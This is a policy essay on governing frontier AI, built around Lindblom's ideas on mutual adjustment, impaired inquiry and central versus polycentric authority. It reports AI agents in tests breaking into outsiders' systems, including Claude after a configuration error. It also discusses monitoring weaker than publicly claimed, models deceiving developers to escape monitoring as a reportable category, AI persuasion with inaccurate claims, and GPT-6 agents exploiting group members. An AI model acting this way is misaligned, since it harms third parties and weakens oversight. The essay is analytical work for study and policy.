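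All four took place in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

Mutual adjustment worked here roughly as Lindblom hoped. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for the same problem, and preparing records for an evaluator exposed a gap in Anthropic's search. METR also did an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. But the January case went unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic might not have looked for it if OpenAI had disclosed nothing.

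The legal reporting channels fit these events badly. California's reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company can fail to understand a warning for two months without missing the deadline. The state's definition of a reportable incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, but it also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents may have met that test, but Anthropic's four cases probably did not, because Claude had been told that the systems weren't real. The EU's five-day deadline for reporting cyber breaches looks more suitable, but it is unclear how far the EU's rules apply to a model that a company is still testing internally. Neither California's rules nor the EU's would have required anyone to tell Australia.

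Mengesha's registry might have helped with notification. If OpenAI had filed a plan to warn owners within two days when its agents entered their systems, Australian officials could have held the company to that plan. But the plan would not have helped until OpenAI's staff realised that an agent had entered a system.

A company that discloses an incident also gets to interpret it first. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter, according to the campaigner Nathan Calvin, whose list of complaints is reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The configuration error explains how Claude reached the internet, but outsiders can judge what it did there only if they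 see the transcripts.

In September OpenAI committed to regular disclosure. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will investigate and publish examples of models behaving in unintended ways. OpenAI released it with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so it helps most when the company would rather disclose a problem than hide it.

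### What METR saw in Anthropic's evidence

Evaluators can look at evidence that a company won't publish. In October, three METR researchers reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims nobody had given them. They worked from the internal version, so they saw examples Anthropic had withheld from the public one.

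In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to do such harm, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

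The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They did not change METR's overall verdict, which rested mostly on the models' limits. But someone who read only the published version had reason to trust the monitoring more than METR did. That error will become more serious as models improve, because verdicts will then depend more on monitoring.

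Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, and did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, but says none of its conclusions changed.

Other METR reviews followed a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that an earlier Anthropic model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but only because of evidence from other sources. It found that Anthropic had relied on a weak staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". In November, METR again found the risk low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

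METR's longer study of Anthropic that autumn estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study was also supposed to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check midway. A rival deciding whether to match a slowdown would want to know how that computing power was divided.

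METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. It took no payment from Anthropic, but an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill still has a reason to soften its criticism.

### Trade secrets, security and misuse

Anthropic argues that the evidence it redacted in November could speed up its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model gives this argument some support, because research methods can help a laggard catch up, and a decisive race is most dangerous when rivals are level. The argument is much weaker for evidence about whether monitoring works, because learning that a monitor had missed something would not speed rivals up much and might lead them to check their own monitors.

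METR can at least tell readers when its findings depend on redacted evidence, so they know to be cautious, but this helps only if they have good reason to trust METR.

Sharing a secret with another organisation gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models in March, and in May tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. It believes that they got nothing sensitive. If five organisations hold a secret and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of losing it in a given year, the chance that at least one loses it is nearly 10 per cent. An evaluator can reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive material on the developer's computers and taking no copies.

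Technical details of an attack can help criminals repeat it, but other developers may need the same details to protect themselves. Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the manufacturer first and publish after there has been time to fix it. AI developers could similarly tell victims immediately, warn other developers in confidence and publish a general account later. The confidential warnings would not reach companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, some of which may have the same weakness.

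Governments also keep secrets. Hiscott and colleagues report that in August the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models. Hiding the exact tests may be justified, because a developer that knew them could train a model to pass. That reason does not justify hiding which models the government tests or what happens when one fails.

The safest facts to publish are the dates when staff first saw a warning sign, when they understood it, and when they told each person or government affected. These dates would not help a rival build a better model or a criminal break into anything, and they would have shown Australians whether OpenAI was slow to notice the Medicare breach or to admit it. But they can embarrass a company or expose it to lawsuits, so companies are unlikely to publish them consistently unless a law requires it.

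## Impaired inquiry: when citizens and officials cannot detect errors

Publishing the dates of an incident helps only if somebody reads them and understands what they mean. Lindblom came to doubt that people were good at this, arguing in *Inquiry and Change* (1990) that social influences damage people's ability to think about their own problems, and do so in much the same way for everyone. Even fierce competition between partisans can then leave a mistake uncorrected, because every side makes it.

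### Probing and what impairs it

Lindblom used "probing" to mean the everyday work of finding out what is going on and what one wants. He thought people form their wants by asking questions, trying things and arguing, rather than simply discovering them. For example, a nurse whose hospital plans to let an AI system rank emergency patients has to learn what the system does, imagine working with it, and decide how much she minds.

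Impairment is a lasting reduction in this ability, caused by social influences. For example, a voter who learned at school that decent people don't question the police is impaired. Misremembering a crime figure is only a mistake, and the limits of memory and calculation on which Lindblom had based his case against planners are innate, so neither counts as impairment.

Publishers Weekly's review of *Inquiry and Change* lists peer pressure, illiteracy and propaganda among the causes of impaired inquiry. *Lindblom's lament* adds concentrated media ownership, state monopolies on information and social inequality. Lindblom said in a 2000 interview with the Dutch magazine *Facta*, which Social Science Works later put online, that elites had once relied on violence but found it more efficient in the long run to teach respect for hierarchy, trust in leaders and fear of equality. He did not think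 elites conspired, because they come to believe the message themselves. He complained that American schools tell children to vote but also teach them that any further involvement in politics is dirty.

Competition among ideas corrects errors only if the ideas differ. Lindblom said that companies' advertising messages overlap, as do most politicians' messages, so citizens hear few real alternatives despite the number of messages. If two parties argue over whether a new motorway should run east or west of a river, but both assume that traffic can only grow, neither has a reason to check that assumption. Similar AI models on a panel can likewise all miss the same flaw.

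Lindblom still thought more competition among ideas was the best remedy available. He wanted to bar companies from political campaigning and from funding research, and saw no reason a market economy needed advertising. But he was deeply pessimistic about quick progress, writing that "the train of enlightenment forever runs behind." That delay is a serious problem if the harm cannot be undone.

### Two ways to guide a society

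One response to poor public thinking is to give experts more control. Lindblom called this the vision of a scientifically guided society, which gives science, including social science, the leading role. In *Learning While Doing*, Moore describes how such a society would deal with crime. Researchers would measure the problem, find its causes, design a remedy and test it, and officials would act only on remedies that passed. Moore objects that this process is often too slow and lets too few people take part.

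Lindblom preferred a self-guiding society, in which citizens keep examining both ends and means, and experts help them without taking over. For example, an evaluator might estimate how much an AI model would help someone build a weapon, while citizens and their representatives decide how much of that risk to accept. In his chapter on *Professional Impairment*, Lindblom gives another reason not to defer to experts, arguing that social scientists are impaired too, since they went to the same schools as everyone else.

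The weakness of a self-guiding society is that it relies on the people whose thinking Lindblom considered impaired. He admitted to feeling torn about this. He thought the US Constitution had enormous shortcomings, but the idea of his fellow citizens writing a new one horrified him.

### Agreement as a warning sign

Lindblom treated widespread agreement as evidence of impairment. People live in different circumstances, so they should reach different answers to complicated questions of value if they think freely. When almost everyone in an unequal society approved of hierarchy, he suspected that something other than their own thinking had produced the agreement. According to the publisher's description on Schweitzer Online, he measured a society's competence by its discord over ends, values or purposes.

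One objection is that people may agree because they are right. The evidence explains why almost everyone accepts that smoking causes cancer. The essay *On “aiming for convergence on truth”* discusses the stronger claim that people who get closer to the truth will inevitably agree more, and finds it a little too optimistic. Lindblom could reply that he was mainly concerned with values, but people can also agree on values for good reasons. Most people now condemn slavery, for example, and that agreement doesn't seem to be a failure to think.

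The charge of impairment is also hard to refute, because the accuser can treat any denial as a symptom. If nobody escapes impairment, as Lindblom said, his own suspicion of hierarchy might partly reflect the influence of the university where he spent his career.

Researchers can test whether people agree because of evidence or influence by asking what would change their minds. Agreement based on evidence should hold among people with different teachers, news sources and interests, and should weaken if the evidence does. If people agree because of influence, their views should change with that influence, even if the evidence stays the same.

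Chinese provinces introduced new school textbooks at different times between 2004 and 2010, so researchers could compare students who had used the new books with students who had used the old ones. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni et al., 2017) found that those who had used the new books thought better of China's government and were more sceptical of free markets. The timing had nothing to do with how well the government or free markets worked, so the books must have changed the students' views. This shows that the books influenced students, but not necessarily that they impaired students' ability to detect errors, because the old books had also promoted particular views.

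*The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019) reports an experiment that comes closer to measuring impairment. Chen and Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools to bypass internet censorship. Access alone made little difference, because most students did not look for censored news. Students who were also temporarily encouraged to read it kept reading it after the encouragement ended. They could already judge the news for themselves but lacked the habit of looking for it, which proved fairly easy to restore.

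One could apply the same test to the belief, common among American AI executives and officials, that competition with China makes it too risky for the United States to slow AI development. If evidence supports this belief, analysts who gain nothing from faster development should reach the same conclusion from their own sources. People who hold the belief should also be able to say what finding would change their minds.

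A more direct test is to give people sound and unsound arguments for the same view. If both kinds persuade them equally, their agreement is poor evidence that the view is true. Experiments on AI persuasion have come close to this test.

### How language models persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models about it for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

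A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points. Conversation with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that other research has found larger effects from tailoring, so the question is still open.

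Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. They also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims, and what made a model more persuasive often made it less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Ten times more computing power in training** | +1.6 | Higher, among models given the same later training |
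| **Telling the model to use facts and evidence** | +2.3 | 62% instead of 78% for the March 2025 GPT-4o |
| **GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024** | +3.5 | 12.5 points lower |
| **Picking the reply that another model predicts will persuade best** | +2.3 for open models | 2.2 points lower |
| **Training open models on earlier persuasive conversations** | No clear effect | 4.9 points higher |

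The most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points. With it, the model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30 per cent of them inaccurate. That is six or seven errors per conversation, compared with about one under average conditions. The errors seem to have been a by-product, since a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one told to use real ones.

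A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders, including four world champion debaters. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did. AI lost its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching when the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed.

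Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Whether they thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. By the test above, agreement in such conversations is weak evidence of who is right. But participants were talking to a stranger, with no opponent present to challenge the claims, so the result does not show that a public debate would fail in the same way.

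The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A single conversation therefore doesn't impair anyone in Lindblom's sense, which requires lasting damage to the ability to think, not just a changed opinion. Regular use might be different, but these experiments didn't test it.

Giving every campaign the same AI would not necessarily make the contest fair. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the companies that supply the models could decide which positions their models will generate arguments for. Rival campaigns could then all lack the same argument, the kind of gap that Lindblom thought competition would not fill.

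### Writing and opinions that become more alike

AI can also narrow debate when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave many language models the same open-ended requests and found that different companies' models often produced very similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of them compared it to a river.

People who write with these models also come to write somewhat more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal and colleagues asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics such as food and festivals. Some received AI suggestions as they typed, which made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. The study was small and looked at style, so it doesn't show that the participants' opinions became more alike.

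AI writing assistants can also shift people's opinions. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026), people wrote about political questions with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their own views moved towards that side, and warning them about the bias did not prevent it. The researchers biased the assistant deliberately, so the study does not measure how slanted ordinary assistants are. If millions of people on opposite sides of politics used the same slanted assistant, their views could converge without any of them learning anything.

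### Imitating public opinion

Officials need to know what people want, and AI can mislead them about this even if they never read AI propaganda. Lindblom expected neglected groups to make themselves heard, but AI can now produce letters and survey answers from invented people.

In *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation*, Kreps and Kriner (2023) tested whether legislators respond differently to emails written by AI. In 2020 they sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. The reply rate was less than two percentage points lower for the GPT-3 emails. A reply does not mean that the legislator changed a vote, but offices that cannot recognise invented constituents will have trouble knowing how many real ones care about an issue.

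Polls are also vulnerable to AI-generated answers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8 per cent of the checks meant to catch bots and careless people. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers could have changed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US election. Those polls were close, and reversing a large lead would take many more fake answers. Pollsters can protect themselves by recruiting people by post or interviewing them in person, though this costs more.

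*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026), by Schroeder and colleagues, warns that groups of AI agents could maintain convincing identities for months and make a fringe view look popular. The paper is a forecast and does not measure how often such groups have succeeded. If they succeeded, they would undermine Lindblom's own test, because fake accounts can manufacture discord as easily as agreement. To apply the test, an observer would have to know how many of those arguing were real people.

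### AI that corrects mistakes

The same ability to supply facts quickly can also weaken false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the AI's claims and found one misleading and none false.

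This lasted much better than the political persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, although they waited longer to follow up. One possible reason is that the AI addressed each person's own evidence, on a question with a factual answer.

AI can also spread conspiracy theories. In a later study, Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it could lower it among people who had been unsure. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote the theories. Truth therefore had an advantage only because someone had given the model that instruction, not because participants protected themselves.

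AI has also helped groups find common ground. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) tested a system from Google DeepMind with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted statements that it predicted the group would endorse, the members criticised the leading draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views were less divided afterwards. A further trial with about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population had similar results. The study did not establish whether the groups' views were still less divided months later.

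Lindblom might have distrusted an agreement that a single company's model had helped write. The revised statements did take account of the minority's criticisms, which is some reassurance. Researchers could also give the same opinions to several AI mediators. If the groups reached different positions depending on the mediator, that would suggest the agreement reflected the mediator's influence more than the members' own views.

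The evidence on fact-checking is more mixed. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, accuracy ratings from a language model with web search closely matched those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). But *Fact-Checking Information from Large Language Models Can Decrease Headline Discernment* (DeVerna and colleagues, 2024) found that people do not always benefit from such checks. It reports an experiment in which 2,159 Americans saw true and false political headlines, some with ChatGPT's verdict attached. ChatGPT identified 90 per cent of the false headlines, yet its verdicts did not make people better overall at telling true from false. It wrongly called some true headlines false, and people believed those less. When its verdict on a false headline was unsure, people believed the headline more. Fact-checks written by humans did help. The study used a 2023 model without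 web search, so current systems should make fewer of these mistakes, but readers would still need to know when to trust them.

### From experiments to elections

Most of this evidence comes from paid, attentive volunteers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports that AI agents also persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, but again in experiments. Outside experiments, voters can end the conversation, and they also hear from opponents, friends and the news. If a campaign got 5 per cent of the electorate to have a conversation like those in the 2026 study, and the lasting effect was 1.9 points, average opinion would move by less than a tenth of a point, which could matter only in a very close contest.

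That calculation assumes one conversation with one campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A slight slant that reached all of them repeatedly could have a larger effect than any campaign, and it would be harder to detect because there would be few unaffected people to compare them with. Nobody has shown that this is happening. Researchers could look for it as they did with the Chinese textbooks. They would find a chatbot whose developer changed its answers on an issue in one country before another, then compare how opinion changed in the two countries.

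## A central authority, many centres, or a mixture

If citizens and officials notice a dangerous mistake too late, or all make the same one, competition among them will not correct it. One remedy is to give a single authority the power to stop any developer. The case for this is strongest where one careless developer can harm everyone even if the others adjust to one another well.

### The unilateralist's curse

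Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in a 2016 paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus. Each estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and may be mistaken. The step happens if even one person favours it, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone. The larger the group, the more likely that somebody is far too optimistic.

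If five developers could each release a dangerous model, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one would make that mistake would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If a release needed the approval of three of the five, a dangerous model would be released only about 0.9 per cent of the time.

A single regulator who judged no better than one developer would be wrong 10 per cent of the time. That is much safer than leaving five developers free to act alone, but much worse than a majority vote among them. A regulator should therefore have the sole power to permit a release but consult several judges before using it. Consulting them helps only if they make different mistakes, as with the jury theorem.

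Requiring everyone's approval causes the opposite problem. If each developer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe and useful model dangerous, at least one of the five will block it 41 per cent of the time. The rule can still be worthwhile when a needless delay would do far less harm than a wrong approval, as with a rocket that might explode. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that before a rocket launch every station answers in turn, and one "no-go" is enough to hold the rocket.

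Bostrom and his co-authors proposed that people in this position share their reasons, or act only when the group as a whole would approve. They did not conclude that the world needs a central authority. Developers could adopt the proposed rule themselves, but a developer that refused could still release its model. The argument for a central authority is that it can bind developers that do not agree.

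Some harms also come too quickly, or are too final, to correct later. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it can't recall the copies. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent it. They mention stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices move by a preset amount, so nobody has to decide during a panic. An AI regulator could similarly announce in advance which test results will halt a training run.

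### What can go wrong at the centre

A central authority's errors apply everywhere. If it requires a test that misses some kind of flaw, every developer can pass with that flaw, and some may drop other tests that would have caught it. An overcautious rule also affects every developer. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes how, after the United States tightened its approval of medicines in 1962, critics complained of a "drug lag" that kept good treatments from patients. The critics had evidence because some of the drugs had reached patients in Britain earlier. If one body regulated AI for the whole world, there would be no other regulator to compare it with.

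Companies that want weak rules can also get them more easily if they need to persuade only one regulator. Hashim writes that Anthropic had long justified leading the field partly by saying this would give it influence in Washington, which it could use to argue for adequate safety policy. He thinks the company's leaked draft bill put its business interests first. Industry can also weaken rules when authority is dispersed, as it helped to do in California and New York, but Illinois could still add an audit that those two states had left out.

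The greatest danger of a central authority may be its power. An authority that can stop every developer could favour friendly companies or keep the most capable models for its own government. As AI becomes more capable, the people in charge might become harder to remove.

Lindblom's work suggests that such an authority would not act with a single purpose, because mutual adjustment also happens inside central bodies. A regulator inside the US Commerce Department would work beside officials whose job is to promote American exports. It would need money from Congress and information from intelligence agencies, and the armed forces might want the models it wished to stop. These partisans would keep bargaining with, deferring to and threatening one another. A central authority adds a procedure for ending the dispute with a decision that binds everyone, which is valuable when delay is dangerous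 but does not ensure that the decision is wise.

### Polycentric governance

Polycentric governance is rule by several partly independent centres of authority with overlapping responsibilities. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren developed the idea in 1961, the year of Lindblom's paper on the budget. Reformers at the time wanted to merge the many small governments in American metropolitan areas. Ostrom and his colleagues replied that separate governments could work as a system if they took account of one another, competed, made contracts and had some central means of settling disputes. A small town might run its own patrols but share a crime laboratory with its neighbours.

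Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife, studied how farmers and fishers manage shared water and fish. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that lasting arrangements tend to have clear boundaries, monitors who answer to the users, inexpensive ways to settle disputes, and penalties that start small. In larger systems, small groups work within bigger ones.

Polycentric governance needs more structure than partisan mutual adjustment, because its centres have recognised authority and usually accept some common rules, while partisans may have neither.

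In 2009 Elinor Ostrom argued that cities and countries should act on climate change without waiting for a global treaty. That makes sense for carbon dioxide because the harm adds up tonne by tonne, so a city's cuts help even if its neighbours do nothing (though factories may move to avoid the rules). Some harms from AI add up in a similar way. A state that makes hiring software less discriminatory helps its own residents, whatever other states do. But if one release could cause a catastrophe, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer, even if nearly all centres are well governed.

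Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a polycentric design for AI in which power is divided, as in a federal constitution, among people, the state, enterprises and certain advanced AI systems. They treat these AI systems as a fourth actor in society because of the effects they have, without claiming that they are conscious or are persons. Their framework could help lawmakers notice power that no existing law covers. But they limit it to market democracies and leave authoritarian states for separate study, so it does not address dangers that arise elsewhere.

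### An experiment with AI agents

Many centres might at least restrain abuses of power, if people who are badly treated can leave one for another. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) works out when the threat of leaving is effective and then tests the idea with AI agents.

In their model, the *m* members of a group share a fixed cost, *κ*, so each bears *κ*/*m* per round. One member, the centre, makes the group's decisions, and every other member loses *ℓ* per round by giving up control. Joining is therefore worthwhile if the saving, *κ* − *κ*/*m*, is at least *ℓ*. This saving grows with *m*, which favours large groups.

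The centre can exploit a member by taking *d* from it in each round. The member cannot leave for *L* rounds, and then notices and leaves with probability *α*. A departure raises the centre's own share of the cost by *κ*/[*m*(*m* − 1)]. If *κ* is 1, this is 0.17 in a group of three but only 0.001 in a group of thirty, so the centre of a large group hardly misses one member. If the game continues after each round with probability *δ*, the threat of departure deters the centre when

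*αδᴸκ* / [*m*(*m* − 1)] ≥ *d*(1 − *δᴸ*).

The left side represents what the centre expects to lose after the member leaves, and the right side what it gains before then.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set *κ* = 1, *ℓ* = 0.6, *d* = 0.4, *δ* = 0.99, *L* = 5 and *α* = 1. With these values, agents benefit from joining groups of three or more, and the threat that members will leave deters the centre from exploiting them in groups of up to seven. Thirty agents divided into groups of three to seven would form between five and ten groups. A single group of thirty would take the fewest resources to run, but its centre would have little reason to treat its members well.

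If exploited members left only half the time, the largest safe group would have five members. The threat of leaving would protect nobody, whatever the size of the group, if members could never leave. That is a serious problem for a world authority, since no one can move out of its reach. Courts, elections or audits would have to protect people instead, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues accept that such mechanisms could keep larger groups honest.

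The experiment consisted of ten simulations, each with thirty agents powered by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Five simulations began with every agent under one centre, and the other five began with every agent on its own. Each simulation had twenty periods of five rounds. Exploited agents had to leave at the end of a period but could later get a chance to rejoin.

| | Began under one centre | Began independent |
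|---|---|---|
| **Periods with at least two groups of three to seven** | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| **How often members were exploited after the first period** | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| **Centres' share of the gains from forming groups** | 104.4% | 91.9% |

Several centres emerged in every simulation, but no arrangement lasted. Groups grew to as many as 14 members, exploited them, lost them and formed again. In simulations where all the agents began under one centre, ordinary members ended up slightly worse off than if they had stayed independent, so the centres' share exceeds 100 per cent.

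The researchers also gave a more capable model, GPT-6 Sol, 1,988 of the decisions about exploitation that Luna had faced. Sol began exploiting at least one more member in 42 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for Luna. When only Sol chose to exploit, its explanations mostly stressed that new or returning members would replace those who left, while Luna's stressed the higher costs that would follow. The explanations may not reveal what caused the choices, but Sol's point was sound, because losing a member is a weak punishment if another soon arrives.

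That also limits what we can conclude about the theory from the experiment. The formula assumes that nobody replaces a departing member, but the simulations allowed replacements. Agents spent less than 30 per cent of their time in groups of three to seven, and even in those groups Luna began new exploitation in about a fifth of its decisions. The decisions within a simulation also influenced one another, so the percentages from these ten runs may not hold elsewhere.

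A more basic limit in applying the study to frontier AI is that its centres harm only their own members. Customers who dislike a developer's terms can switch to a rival, but the developer's model may also endanger people who were never its customers. The study therefore supports having several centres to protect against abuse by those in charge, but offers little guidance on preventing a catastrophe.

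### The shadow of hierarchy

A central authority can also influence a negotiation without deciding its outcome, because the negotiators know it may impose a solution if they fail to agree. Scharpf calls this the shadow of hierarchy.

Suppose a shared testing standard would cost one developer $5 million a year and another $20 million. The second developer refuses because it pays nothing if there is no agreement. But if Congress will impose a cruder rule costing each of them $30 million unless they agree, both prefer the shared standard. The threat weakens the veto of anyone who prefers the status quo, because the status quo would no longer continue if talks failed. Congress does not need to know the best standard to make this threat, which fits Lindblom's view of what central bodies can manage. However, the developers would also prefer a useless standard costing $1 million to the cruder rule,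 so legislators still have to judge whether an agreement is good enough to make a law unnecessary.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 looks like a case of this. In an announcement quoted by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, OpenAI said it would begin with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The government had no statutory power to demand the delay. OpenAI may have complied to avoid a compulsory system, or simply to stay on good terms with an important customer.

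The threat of legislation has to be credible. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks and became binding only when legislators put it into law. AI companies that expect Congress to do nothing have less reason to agree on anything demanding, so a serious bill can influence them even before it passes.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three such bills that were before Congress by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

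| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main sponsors** | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Who tests models** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Government's role before release** | Can block a dangerous model | Must approve each advanced model | Sets standards that models must meet, and can block them |
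| **Limits on the pace of development** | None | None | Regulator can require them |

All three give one authority the power to stop a model, which addresses the unilateralist's curse. They differ on what happens when officials are slow or undecided. Under the FRONTIER Act a developer can go ahead unless the government acts, while under the MONITOR Act the developer has to wait. Waiting is safer if the model is dangerous, but it needlessly delays a model that is not.

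The FRONTIER Act leaves the most to bodies other than the federal regulator. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, explains that the July version kept the June draft's licensed outside organisations and its role for state attorneys general. That version would also have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to the essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The essay's main complaint is that the Act does little to set up the office that would carry it out. A regulator with few staff would depend heavily on the organisations it licensed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the November revision made the federal rules a minimum and added self-improving AI to the catastrophic risks the Act covers.

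The SAFE AI Act centralises the most. It would bring testing into government and let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, or how much computing power and other resources go into them. The regulator could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would amount to a power to ban its full automation. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties, so courts would provide a second check if the regulator missed something, and states would provide a third. Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill was the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

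The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the slower measures would begin in July 2028. According to Hashim and colleagues, some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor by itself as early as the summer of 2027. Until the slower measures began, officials could halt a model but might lack the evaluators they need to identify which one to halt.

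A fourth bill would settle more of the question in the statute. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that it would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. A ban leaves officials less room for favouritism, though they would still have to decide which systems it covered. Congress would also have to vote directly on the kind of question Lindblom in 1979 called a grand issue, instead of letting a series of smaller decisions settle it.

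### A global framework and a draft treaty

An American law could not stop a developer in another country from making the same mistake. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The call leaves open what the overseers could do. They might inspect data centres and halt training runs, or only publish advice, as the UN's scientific panel already does. If enforcement depended on the Security Council, the United States, China and the three other permanent members could each veto it, so even a body with worldwide reach would be unable to act against the countries that matter most.

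*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a much more specific plan. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the level at which California's law begins to apply. Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, track AI chips, and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A hidden cluster of that size, running at full speed, would need about two years to reach the training limit.

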